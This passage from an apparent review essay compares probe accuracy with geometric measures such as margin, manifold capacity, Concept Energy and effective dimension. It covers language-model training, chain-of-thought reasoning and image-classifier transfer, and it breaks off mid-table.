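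Wilam trained linear probes on the residual stream at one layer for 164 constructs and tested them on prompts built from patterns absent from their training data. Testing on new patterns matters because each construct has at most 2,880 prompts, and a hyperplane in 2,240 dimensions can separate almost any labelling of that many points in general position. Wilam also trained control probes on shuffled labels. Their held-out accuracy was 0.50 and their margins stayed near zero.

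| Training tokens | Median probe accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.999 | 14.8 |

Accuracy was already almost at its maximum at the first trained checkpoint, which comes after 0.2% of the training in this record. At each trained checkpoint, between 145 and 148 of the 164 constructs had an accuracy of at least 0.99, and the lowest accuracy for any construct was 0.902. With 1,440 test prompts, the difference between an accuracy of 0.998 and 0.999 is one or two prompts.

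The margin kept changing. It rose for 128 of the 164 constructs between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, then fell for 149 of the 164 between 84 billion tokens and the end of training. The final median margin was 7% higher than at 4.19 billion tokens, so a study that compared only those two checkpoints would have missed most of the rise and fall.

Using AUC or a harder task did not restore the detail lost when accuracy leveled off. The median AUC was 1.000 at every trained checkpoint. Wilam also trained probes to distinguish two grammatical roles of the same token, such as "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension. These probes scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the untrained model but had a median accuracy of 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint on.

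Wilam's margin is the signed distance of a held-out prompt from the boundary, not the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, so the median describes a typical prompt rather than the hardest one. It is measured in the probe's own units, so a change in the scale of the activations or weights is enough to change it. The margin began to fall at about the same time as the raw size of the model's response to the constructs, so smaller activations may explain part of the decline.

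The counts make it very unlikely that the margins rose and fell by chance, although the constructs are not fully independent. Of the 169 constructs in the wider study, 69 are names of Python exceptions, whose margins probably change together.

Dividing the margin by the spread of the probe's scores within each class would help explain the changes. In the Gaussian example, accuracy depends only on this ratio. If the ratio also rose and fell, then separability improved and partly declined, and accuracy in OpenCoder leveled off because it had lost resolution. If the ratio stayed constant, only the scale changed. The published margins alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

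### The neurons and directions keep changing

One result in Wilam's (2026) companion study of the same model, *Representational drift in a code model*, concerns individual neurons rather than probe accuracy. The study followed the "carriers" of each construct, which are the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly to its grammatical role. A neuron here is one of the 147,456 hidden units in the model's MLP layers.

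Some constructs largely determine what must come next. A "for" loop's header, for instance, has to end with a colon. Sixteen constructs had positions like this, and Wilam measured the model's prediction loss directly in 24 series of them. The loss fell in 15 series during the first 84 billion tokens. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed flat in 20 series, rose in four and fell in none.

The carriers kept changing for all 169 constructs. About 16% of the carriers differ between two draws of prompts at the same checkpoint, so Wilam subtracted this noise. After the subtraction, 40% of the carriers changed over a gap of 20,000 to 30,000 training steps at 84 billion tokens, and 30% still did near the end of training. To test whether the method could detect that carriers had stopped changing, Wilam inserted artificial stopping points into the data. The method detected 99% of the abrupt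 stops, but it could not detect gradual ones that began at a trillion tokens or later.

The model's predictions depend on the carriers. Removing the current carriers increased the loss more than removing the same number of random neurons. The median difference was 0.06 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. The last two have wide, overlapping 95% intervals (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70), so it is less certain that this dependence kept growing after 84 billion tokens. But when Wilam removed the 84-billion-token carriers from the final model, the effect was indistinguishable from that of removing random neurons, so the function had moved to other neurons while the loss stayed the same.

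A network can change which neurons represent a concept without making its classes any easier or harder to separate. If two coordinates of every activation swap places, a retrained probe can swap the corresponding weights and make exactly the same predictions, so its accuracy stays the same no matter how many items it is tested on. The margin, the manifold capacity and the distances between points also stay the same.

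One possible cause is the constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving after the loss has settled. When the learning rate decayed in a separate branch of training, turnover slowed for all 169 constructs. But the training data changed at the same time, so the slowdown could be due to either change or both.

Researchers had already seen directions shift during training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for nine language tasks on checkpoints of BERT, a 2018 language model. The checkpoints covered two million training steps and five random initializations. For part of speech, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, passed 90% of its final value within the first 10,000 steps.

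They then measured the angle between the subspaces spanned by the probes' weights at successive checkpoints, where 0° means identical and 90° means perpendicular. The subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and still by 5° to 20° at the end of training. Because the later checkpoints are much farther apart, the turning per step slowed far more than the turning per checkpoint.

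Rotation of a subspace, like turnover of neurons, does not imply a change in separability. But Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also found that the description length for part of speech kept falling after F1 had levelled off. Their version of description length counts the bits needed to encode both the labels and the probe, so the decrease may reflect more confident predictions, a simpler probe or both. More confident predictions would suggest that F1 is too coarse to register the change, since it counts only which predictions are correct.

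### What the loss is sensitive to

Concept Energy is a geometric measure of how a model's prediction loss responds to a concept's directions. Wang and colleagues computed it for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two language models with public training checkpoints.

At each chosen token, they calculated the gradient *g* of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase the loss fastest. They then took the subspace *U* spanned by a probe's weights and measured the share of the squared gradients that lies within it:

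share = Σ ‖*U*ᵀ*g*‖² / Σ ‖*g*‖².

A random subspace with *k* of the *d* dimensions would have an expected share of *k*/*d*. Wang and colleagues therefore computed

log₂( share / (*k*/*d*) )

for the real labels and subtracted the same quantity for a control task with random labels. The difference is the Concept Energy.

For example, the part-of-speech probe uses 15 of Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradients. If the probe's subspace captured 5.9%, four times as much, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio would be 2. If the control's value were 0.5, the Concept Energy would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

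The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. These counts depend on how the researchers define the main event in the Concept Energy curve. The table shows for how many concepts this event came before, at about the same time as, or after the steepest rise in decodability.

| Event in the Concept Energy curve | Pythia-410M (earlier / same / later) | Pythia-1B (earlier / same / later) |
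|---|---|---|
| First peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first peak fits the hypothesis that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept before the concept becomes easy to decode. There is little sign of a consistent order under the third definition.

All these comparisons concern the rise of the probe score, so they provide little evidence about the plateau. The later peaks are more relevant. In each model, about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some of the fluctuations continued after decodability had stabilized.

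Probe accuracy can also stay level while a model's output changes. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each model's predictions matched the overall frequencies of tokens in text. The match was closest at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, and the predictions then moved away from these frequencies. Probes could still decode a token's frequency from the activations about as well as before.

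Concept Energy measures the sensitivity of the loss, not separability. Two classes could move farther apart without changing it, and it could fall while they stayed in place because the loss became more sensitive to other directions. Wang and colleagues also warn that it does not show that the model relies on a concept. The continuing changes in Concept Energy are therefore evidence that the loss's sensitivity is changing, not that the probe is missing changes in separability.

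*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares two probes for bindings, which link items that belong together in a prompt. One probe uses the full activation, while the other is restricted to directions that affect the model's score for the correct answer. During pretraining, the full probe increasingly outperformed the restricted one at all five usable sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The growing gap might mean that the model stores more information outside those directions, but it could also reflect a change in how much the restriction itself harms a probe.

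### The overall shape of the activations

A final group of studies compares geometry with the language model's loss instead of a probe's accuracy. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of last-layer activations in Pythia and OLMo models. If *pᵢ* is the share of the total variance along principal axis *i*, the effective rank is

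exp( −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* ).

This measure is 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, and about 1.7 if one of the ten contains 90% of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally. Like the participation ratio, it does not use class labels.

The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It dropped quickly while the learning rate was warming up, then grew by a factor of two to three while the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. It fell again as variance became concentrated in the main directions, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly in this last phase.

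Li and colleagues also tested how much the directions with the most variance contribute to accuracy. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, OLMo-2-7B answered 97.0% correctly. Removing the ten directions with the most variance only lowered accuracy to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. The directions with the most variance can therefore be almost irrelevant to a task, so effective rank is a different quantity from separability.

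*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) introduced a measure more closely tied to the model's output. It tests whether the distances between a layer's activations more closely match distances in the subspace the model uses to predict the next token than distances in random subspaces of the same size.

Xu studied seven Pythia models and found that in those with at most 1,024 dimensions, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even though the loss kept improving. Models with at least 2,048 dimensions kept it throughout. In the small models, a few dominant directions had moved away from the subspace used for prediction. Removing those directions restored the alignment, so the structure needed for prediction was still present but had been hidden in the overall distances.

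## Why do probes and capacity disagree while a language model reasons step by step?

A language model that writes out its reasoning computes new activations at every token, so the geometry can change within a single answer as well as during training. Chun, Polo and Chung tracked manifold capacity and probe accuracy through a chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its final answer. After the model had worked out an intermediate result, capacity fell almost to the level of random labels, while probe accuracy stayed high. They concluded that the model retains the result but no longer has it ready for use. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the signal became weaker relative to other variation in the activations, which lowers capacity long before it lowers accuracy much.

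### Two tasks with known intermediate results

In the main task, the model evaluates a tree of Boolean logic. Each node is True or False, and a parent node combines the values of its two children with an operation such as "and" or "xor" (true when exactly one child is true). The model works through the nodes one at a time, and for each it writes a header with the node's number, a logic line that names the children and the operation, and a result line that ends in True or False.

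In the second task, the model reads a description of an applicant in ordinary prose, extracts facts such as age and income, compares them with thresholds, and combines the outcomes. Each problem has seven decisions: four criteria, two groups that each combine two criteria, and a final verdict. For example, an applicant who is 41 and earns $63,000 satisfies a group that requires applicants to be at least 40 and earn at least $60,000.

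Each task has 256 problems. The fixed format puts the same kind of text at the same place in every answer, so the researchers could compare activations across problems. In the Boolean task, they read activations at three positions in each block: the header, the logic line and the result line. The position on the result line comes immediately before the model writes True or False.

For a given node, position and layer, each problem gives one activation, labeled with the node's value. Chun and colleagues computed capacity from these activations. They also trained a hard-margin SVM and a logistic-regression probe on activations from the same positions and evaluated both on test examples.

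### Capacity falls sooner than accuracy

In Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, capacity at layer 20 peaked twice for each node, first when the model solved the node and again when the node's value was needed to solve its parent. Between the peaks, capacity was close to the random baseline.

Accuracy peaked at the same two moments for both the SVM and the logistic probe, but it fell much more slowly than capacity. In the later layers it stayed above 90% for up to two more nodes. Because the two probes behaved alike, the disagreement with capacity doesn't depend on the choice between their objectives.

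At the header and logic positions, capacity for the current node rose first in the middle of the network, in layers 13 to 15. At the result position, it rose strongly in all layers. Once the model moved on to the next node, capacity for the previous one stayed fairly high in the early layers but dropped quickly in layers 13 to 15 and remained low in the layers above them. Probe accuracy rose in a similar pattern, but its later decline was much weaker.

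The side-by-side comparison with probes uses Ministral on the Boolean task. Chun and colleagues also found the two capacity peaks in other models and on the eligibility task, including a version in which the model wrote free sentences instead of filling in a template. The models were not equally good at the tasks:

| Task and prompt | Model | Layer | Every step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
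| Boolean | Ministral 3 8B | 20 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Boolean | Qwen2.5-14B | 26 | 94.5% | 96.9% |
| Boolean | gpt-oss-20b | 13 | 66.4% | 78.1% |
| Eligibility, template | Ministral 3 8B | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Eligibility, free sentences | Ministral 3 8B | 20 | 77.0% | 83.2% |
| Eligibility, free sentences | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 43.4% | 64.8% |

The peaks therefore don't depend on near-perfect performance or on a rigid template. But the size of a peak is harder to interpret when a model makes many mistakes. If activations are labeled with the correct values and the model computes a wrong one, its activation lies among those for a different value, which lowers capacity even if the model represents its own answer clearly. This could explain why capacity was lower at nodes near the root of the tree, where Ministral made more errors in one test.

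### Different directions for solving and recalling

Chun and colleagues then compared the directions of the maximum-margin probes. For a single node, the direction that separated True from False while the model solved the node was nearly perpendicular to the one that did so when the model recalled the node for its parent.

All left children shared one recall direction and all right children shared another, wherever they were in the tree, and these two directions pointed slightly away from each other. Chun and colleagues infer that the model applies the same local rule to every subproblem. A parent's computation would then need at least three directions, one for each child and one for the parent's own value.

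Noise in the estimated directions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison uses the two moments when capacity is highest, which is when the probes should estimate the directions most accurately. The recall directions also agreed well with one another.

During solving, whether nodes shared a direction depended on the position. On the logic line, most nodes had their own direction, and only the leaves of the tree shared one. At the result position, all nodes shared a single direction, which Chun and colleagues interpret as encoding True or False.

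### Is the peak preparation for writing the answer?

The shared direction at the result position suggests that much of the solving peak comes from the model preparing to write its next word. That word is True or False, so the activation has to distinguish the two cases strongly enough for the output layer to choose the right one. After the model has written the word, the activation no longer has to do this.

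Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a similar rise and fall in probe accuracy itself. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on logic puzzles with several candidate answers, where chance accuracy was about 18%. Their probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time from the activation 16 tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

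Just before the model names a wrong candidate, the next word differs from the final answer, so probes can test for each separately. At these positions, a probe trained to identify the upcoming name was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to identify the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) similarly reports that when a model solves systems of equations in writing, each intermediate value becomes readable immediately before the model writes it.

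Preparation for the next word did not dominate when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with a different type of probe. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option the model would mention. The probe for the final answer beat the baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 points for the next option. The final answer was also decodable before the model had mentioned any option.

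In the Boolean task, capacity starts to rise at the header and logic positions, before the point where the next word is True or False. Most nodes have separate directions on the logic line, so the geometry there reflects more than a shared output direction. The early part of the rise may therefore reflect the computation, while the sharp peak at the result position may mostly reflect the upcoming output. We can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributes.

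### What the masking tests rule out

A similar question applies to the second peak, because the model may write the children's values while it computes the parent's value. Chun and colleagues tested this by changing what the model wrote.

In the first test, the logic line still named the children and the operation but left out the children's values. The children's capacity still rose during the parent's computation, with no statistically significant difference from the normal prompt. In a stricter test, the model replaced the whole logical expression with a row of asterisks of the same token length, and the children's capacity rose again. The same happened on the eligibility task when asterisks replaced the logic lines for the groups and the final verdict, and Ministral still got every decision right in all 256 problems.

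These tests are good evidence that the recall peak does not come from preparing to write the children's values. They don't test whether the solving peak comes from preparing to write the node's own result, because the model wrote that result in every version.

The recall peak could also come from the parent's value, which is related to the children's values. If both children are equally likely to be True or False, knowing the result of an "and" lets you guess either child correctly 75% of the time. A measure of the child's separability could therefore rise partly because the model has computed the parent. But if the parent's value produced most of the signal, the directions for the left and right children of an "and" should be similar, and they pointed slightly apart. Repeating the analysis on "xor" parents would settle whether the parent's value contributes, because the result of an "xor"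 gives no information about either child on its own.

The masked model still had to use the children's values, so it makes sense that they became available at the parent's position. Chun and colleagues make the stronger claim that the children's linear separability is functionally necessary for computing the parent. Their test cannot establish this, because they removed text and did not manipulate separability directly.

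### Retained or ready?

Chun and colleagues interpret probe accuracy as a measure of retention, meaning whether a value is still somewhere in the activation, and capacity as a measure of readiness, meaning whether the model can easily compute with that value. They suggest that after each step the model rotates the old value out of the directions it uses for computation, so that the old value doesn't interfere with the next step.

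They connect this to limited space in the residual stream. Keeping every intermediate value of a large tree easily separable at once would use up the available dimensions, so the model spreads the work over time and writes finished results into the text. They call this process dynamic manifold management.

They also list as a limitation that Boolean trees lack the ambiguity of ordinary language, which the eligibility task only partly addresses. Another is that models with 70 billion or more parameters have wider residual streams and might behave differently. The third is that capacity measures only linear separability, so it would miss values that a model uses nonlinearly.

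The argument about space has some independent support. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that each of six language models needs between 70% and 90% of the dimensions of its final activations to predict the next token almost as well as usual, so there may be little unused room. But a True or False value needs only one direction, and even dozens of old values would take up a small part of a stream with thousands of dimensions. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would have to clear them away.

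### How one weak direction separates the two measures

High probe accuracy with low capacity occurs even without a special storage format when a concept lies along one direction that contributes little to the total variance.

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, give an example with four points. Class A is at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and class B is at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A horizontal line separates them with a margin of 1. Projecting the points onto a random line keeps the classes separate only if that line is steep enough. Stretching the points sideways without changing their heights makes this less likely.

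| Horizontal positions | Accuracy | Margin | Margin ÷ largest norm | Random lines that separate the classes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 100% | 1 | 0.71 | 50% | 2.00 |
| ±10 | 100% | 1 | 0.10 | 6.3% | 1.39 |
| ±100 | 100% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 1.34 |

The vertical coordinate could stand for the value of a node the model has already solved, and the horizontal one for the node it is working on now. As the second signal grows, capacity for the first falls, and so does the scaled margin, although the first signal is unchanged. Shi and colleagues prove that classes with a large scaled margin are likely to stay separable after a random projection. When the margin is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of dimensions their guarantee requires.

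One extra direction can raise the critical dimension by at most 1, so a large drop in capacity requires variation in many directions. For a more realistic example, suppose each of 256 activations has 4,096 entries, and every entry varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The concept adds a fixed amount to one entry if the label is True and subtracts the same amount if it is False. The table shows approximate results for several sizes of this shift, including the held-out accuracy of mean-difference probes trained on 256 or 16 other examples.

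| Shift | Share of total variance | Accuracy, 256 training examples | Accuracy, 16 training examples | Critical dimension | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 128 | 0.016 |
| ±3 | 0.2% | 96% | 71% | 110 | 0.018 |
| ±5 | 0.6% | over 99.9% | 93% | 91 | 0.022 |
| ±20 | 9% | 100% | 100% | 27 | 0.074 |

A hard-margin SVM trained on 256 examples would score about the same as the mean-difference probe, because nearly every example is a support vector when there are so many dimensions.

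If the shift shrinks from 20 to 3, capacity falls by three quarters to near the random baseline, while probe accuracy drops only from 100% to 96%. Chun and colleagues observed a similar pattern after the model solved a node. Here, though, the concept stays along the same direction and both measures depend only on the size of the shift relative to the other variation, so the disagreement would be a resolution plateau.

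Keeping the shift at 20 and making all the other variation four times as large has the same effect as reducing the shift to 5. So when a model starts on a new node, the shift may stay the same size while the model's activations contain more unrelated variation.

The example shows that the gap between the two curves is not by itself evidence for rotation. It does not rule rotation out, and the nearly perpendicular solving and recalling directions are some evidence for it. An easy check is to train the probe on fewer examples, as in the column for 16 training examples. If accuracy then falls along with capacity, the signal has probably weakened. If accuracy stays high with very few examples while capacity is near its baseline, a weakening signal of this kind can't explain the gap.

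### The model's weights are learned, like a probe's

Capacity averages over random projections, but a network's later layers read directions learned from a very large number of training tokens, much as a probe learns its direction from examples. With a shift of 3, a layer whose weights already point in the right direction could classify 99.87% of activations correctly. The probe in the table does worse because it has to estimate the direction from 256 examples. A low capacity therefore shows that most directions are poor for reading the value, but the model may still use one of the good ones.

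Trained networks rely on directions with little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify a simple feature and a complicated one perfectly on new inputs. In its next-to-last layer, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for only about 5%, even though the network used both in the same kind of final classification. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested this by adding or subtracting the difference between activations with and without a feature. Flipping the network's answer took a much smaller change for the complicated feature than for the simple one.

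Language models have the same property. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that keeping only the eight directions with the most variance in the middle blocks of GPT-2 preserves about 95% of the variance but raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441.

Quemy shifted GPT-2's final activations by the same distance in different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 0.12 nats for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the predictions were most sensitive.

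These studies show that a network can use a weak signal, so Ministral may still use a node's value after its capacity has dropped. They don't show that it does, because none of them examined the old values in a reasoning chain. High probe accuracy doesn't show this either, because a probe may decode a value that no later computation uses. In a model trained on an arithmetic task, *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found quantities that probes could decode from one part of the network but that did not describe what that part contributed to the output. Some of these quantities were already highly decodable before training.

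### Each token has its own activation

In a transformer, each token has its own residual stream, so the activation at the result position stays the same when the model moves on. If capacity drops two nodes later, that drop is measured on a different activation, which contains whatever attention brought there from earlier tokens. Words such as "compress" and "archive" wrongly suggest that the model solves a node and then changes the stored result.

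The model therefore doesn't need to carry every old value forward, because it can look back at where it wrote them. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, provide direct evidence that models do this. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplications and a path-finding problem step by step, then replaced one intermediate number with a random one. The later steps often changed to match. For example, when they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. The replacement sometimes had no effect, most often because the model had learned a shortcut for easy steps such as multiplying by 1.

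Attention in Ministral fits this account. For each parent and child, Chun and colleagues measured the largest attention weight from the parent's logic text to the child's written result. For direct children, this weight had a correlation of 0.723 with the child's capacity at the parent's position.

They take this as a sign that the model preferentially attends to values that are linearly separable. It is at least as plausible that attention makes the values separable. Capacity here describes the activation at the parent's position, where attention delivers the child's value, so strong attention would bring in a strong signal and raise capacity. On this account, the recall peak marks the arrival of information from earlier text, and capacity is low between the peaks because little of that information is arriving.

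That is compatible with a weaker form of the readiness idea. The child's value is more prominent when the model needs it. But it is still unproven that the kind of prominence measured by capacity makes the value usable, or that the fainter value probes decode in the meantime is unusable.

### What experiment would decide

Chun and colleagues changed the text the model wrote but did not directly change capacity. A decisive experiment would change how strongly the model represents a child's value and test whether the parent's answer changes.

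Suppose a researcher shrinks the difference between True and False along the child's direction at the parent's position until capacity is near the random baseline but probes still score above 90%. If the parent's answers stay correct, the model can use low-capacity information. If errors become common, and an equally large change along an unrelated direction doesn't cause them, the strength of the signal affects the model's answers as well as the measured capacity.

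Attention complicates this test, because a later layer could fetch the child's value again from the text. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a small model that matches brackets, removing the decodable directions for depth and distance from the residual stream had little effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the one bracket that mattered lowered accuracy on long-distance matches by 96.7 percentage points. An experiment on the Boolean tree would therefore also have to block attention to the child's written result.

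Blocking that attention can also test whether the model can use the retained value. After a node is solved, probes can decode its value at the next few positions, where capacity is low. The researcher could choose parents that come soon after their children, hide the children's own blocks from the parent, and leave those later positions visible. If the model still solved the parent, the retained value would be usable despite its low capacity. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model may never have learned to attend to those positions when the written result was available. The researcher could then strengthen the retained value. If the parent's answers recovered as capacity rose, that would be good evidence for readiness in Chun and colleagues' sense. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* used interventions of this type on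 a subspace involved in learning from examples in the prompt. Removing the subspace damaged performance, and restoring it in corrupted runs brought performance back.

Another approach would measure readiness using the model's own later layers instead of random projections. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model writes then or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It then ranks the words the activation tends to bring about. This ranking would not be enough on the Boolean task, because every node uses the same two words, True and False. But a researcher could use the same kind of calculation to measure how much a small push along the old node's direction changes the odds that the model writes True for the parent.

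The solving peak needs a separate test, which could use a prompt that requires a fixed, neutral sentence between the logic line and the result. If capacity peaked at the end of the logic line and fell during that sentence, the peak would come from the computation. If capacity peaked only at the last token before True or False, the peak would more likely come from preparation for the next word.

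## Do models with equal accuracy but different geometry behave differently?

Models with equal accuracy but different geometry often behave differently. Image classifiers that score almost the same on their own classes can differ widely in how well their activations work for recognizing new classes, and the geometry of the original classes helps predict which networks will do well. Networks that separate their own classes more cleanly usually do worse on new ones. In language models, accuracy can also vary enormously while the geometry barely changes.

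### More separation, worse transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They froze the networks and trained linear probes on the last hidden layer to classify images from eight other datasets. This is a standard test of transfer, which is how useful a network's activations are for a task it was not trained on.

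One experiment varied only the temperature of the loss. The network scores each category by the cosine between the activation and that category's weight vector, divided by the temperature. A cosine can't exceed 1, so at a high temperature the network can assign high probability to a category only if that category's activations all point in nearly the same direction.

They measured class separation as

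1 − (average cosine distance within a category / average cosine distance between any two images),

which is 1 if every category has collapsed to a single direction. The last three columns of the table give the accuracy of the new probes.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Dishes of food | Car models | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.56 | 66.0% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
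| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.69 | 60.3% | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 53.7% | 25.7% | 63.2% |

ImageNet accuracy stays within 0.1 points while accuracy at classifying car models falls by almost 20 points. ImageNet accuracy is far below 100%, so a ceiling effect does not explain its stability. The networks differ in a way that ImageNet accuracy does not measure.

The same pattern appeared across nine loss functions, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between class separation and average transfer accuracy. In the most extreme pair, networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy scored 77.0% on ImageNet and 60.3% at classifying car models, with a separation of 0.35. Networks trained with squared error scored 77.2% and 15.3%, with a separation of 0.85.

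Suppose a network trained to distinguish cars from dogs represents sedans at (3, 1), convertibles at (3, −1), and two breeds of dog at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). If training shrinks the second coordinate to zero, cars and dogs remain perfectly separable, and the manifold capacity for that task rises from 2.8 to its maximum of 4. But sedans and convertibles now have identical activations, so no probe can distinguish them.

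Greater separation helps when the new task uses the categories the network was trained on. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet classifier and trained a new one on 40,000 images that the network had not seen. Networks with more separation recovered more of their original accuracy. Of the eight transfer datasets, slightly greater separation helped only on a set of cat and dog breeds, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet categories.

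The disadvantage also mostly disappears if researchers retrain the whole network on the new task instead of freezing it. Average accuracy was then between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses, and the squared-error networks matched the cross-entropy ones at classifying car models. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses mainly changed the last few layers, which retraining changes a lot anyway. The earlier layers still contained information that the last ones had removed.

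An older result suggested that networks benefit from keeping classes mixed in their hidden layers. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019), tracked this mixing, which they call entanglement, in the last block of a ResNet during training on CIFAR-10. Entanglement dropped sharply at first in every layer, then rose again in all but the final one. They attribute the rise to the network learning features that several classes share, and they proposed a training method that deliberately increases entanglement in the hidden layers. A measure that gives lower scores to more entangled layers would have shown these layers getting worse while the network was learning.

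### Too much feature learning

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* tested how transfer changes when training reshapes the activations more strongly. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a scale factor that makes the hidden layers learn faster relative to the output weights. They trained probes on the frozen last layer to classify CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes.

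Transfer improved up to a scale factor of about 0.1 and fell drastically near 1.0. Over the same range, accuracy kept improving on CIFAR-10 test images and on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of them. Someone who tuned the scale factor on CIFAR-10 would therefore have chosen a network that transfers badly.

The manifold capacity of the CIFAR-100 classes fell along with the probe's accuracy on them. The drop came with a larger effective radius in VGG-11 and a larger effective dimension in ResNet-18. These measurements help explain the failure, but they use the CIFAR-100 labels, so they can't predict it on their own.

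### Predicting transfer from the original classes

In a later paper, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou and colleagues asked whether the geometry of the training classes alone could give that warning. They trained several families of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they used two optimizers and varied the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the random seed. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy ranged from 88% to 95%.

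The researchers computed many candidate markers using only CIFAR-10 images, then compared each with the accuracy of a linear probe for CIFAR-100. The markers included accuracy, prediction confidence, the share of active neurons, correlations between neurons, the participation ratio, neural collapse, and the effective dimension, radius and utility from manifold capacity theory.

The table gives the correlations that Chou and colleagues report for two of the markers.

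| Architecture | CIFAR-10 accuracy and transfer | Effective dimension and transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

MobileNet is the most informative case because CIFAR-10 accuracy explains about 1% of the variation in its transfer, while effective dimension explains 88%. The link between dimension and transfer therefore can't be a side effect of differences in accuracy. This is less clear for ResNet-18, where accuracy was already a good predictor of transfer.

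Networks with a higher effective dimension, meaning that their classes varied in more directions, tended to transfer better, as did networks with a higher utility. Because a higher dimension lowers capacity, this doesn't mean that a higher capacity is better. Chou and colleagues suggest that when classes have lost too many of these directions, the network relies on a few features that happen to work for its training classes. For example, it might recognize cows by the grass behind them.

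The pattern also appeared in deeper and shallower networks, with markers computed from training images, and with a subset of ImageNet as the new task. But untrained networks have very high effective dimensions and still transfer poorly, so the marker is useful only for comparing trained networks with similar accuracy. When the new images were corrupted pictures of the original ten classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. This is consistent with Kornblith and colleagues' results, since removing variation within classes should matter mainly when the classes change.

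The participation ratio also predicted transfer well across all the architectures. Because it ignores where the other classes are, much of the useful signal may be how many directions each class varies in. Researchers can measure this without any theory of separability. The study can't show that a higher dimension causes better transfer, because the learning rate and weight decay could affect both.

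### Choosing between two sets of published weights

Chou and colleagues next tested the markers on publicly available models. PyTorch provides two sets of ImageNet weights for many image classifiers, an older set and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. For 20 architectures, they measured each set's effective dimension and utility on ImageNet and predicted that the set with clearly higher values of both would transfer better. They made no prediction if neither set was clearly higher on both. They tested the predictions with linear probes on nine other datasets.

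For one version of the RegNet architecture, RegNet-Y 1.6GF, the two sets compare as follows:

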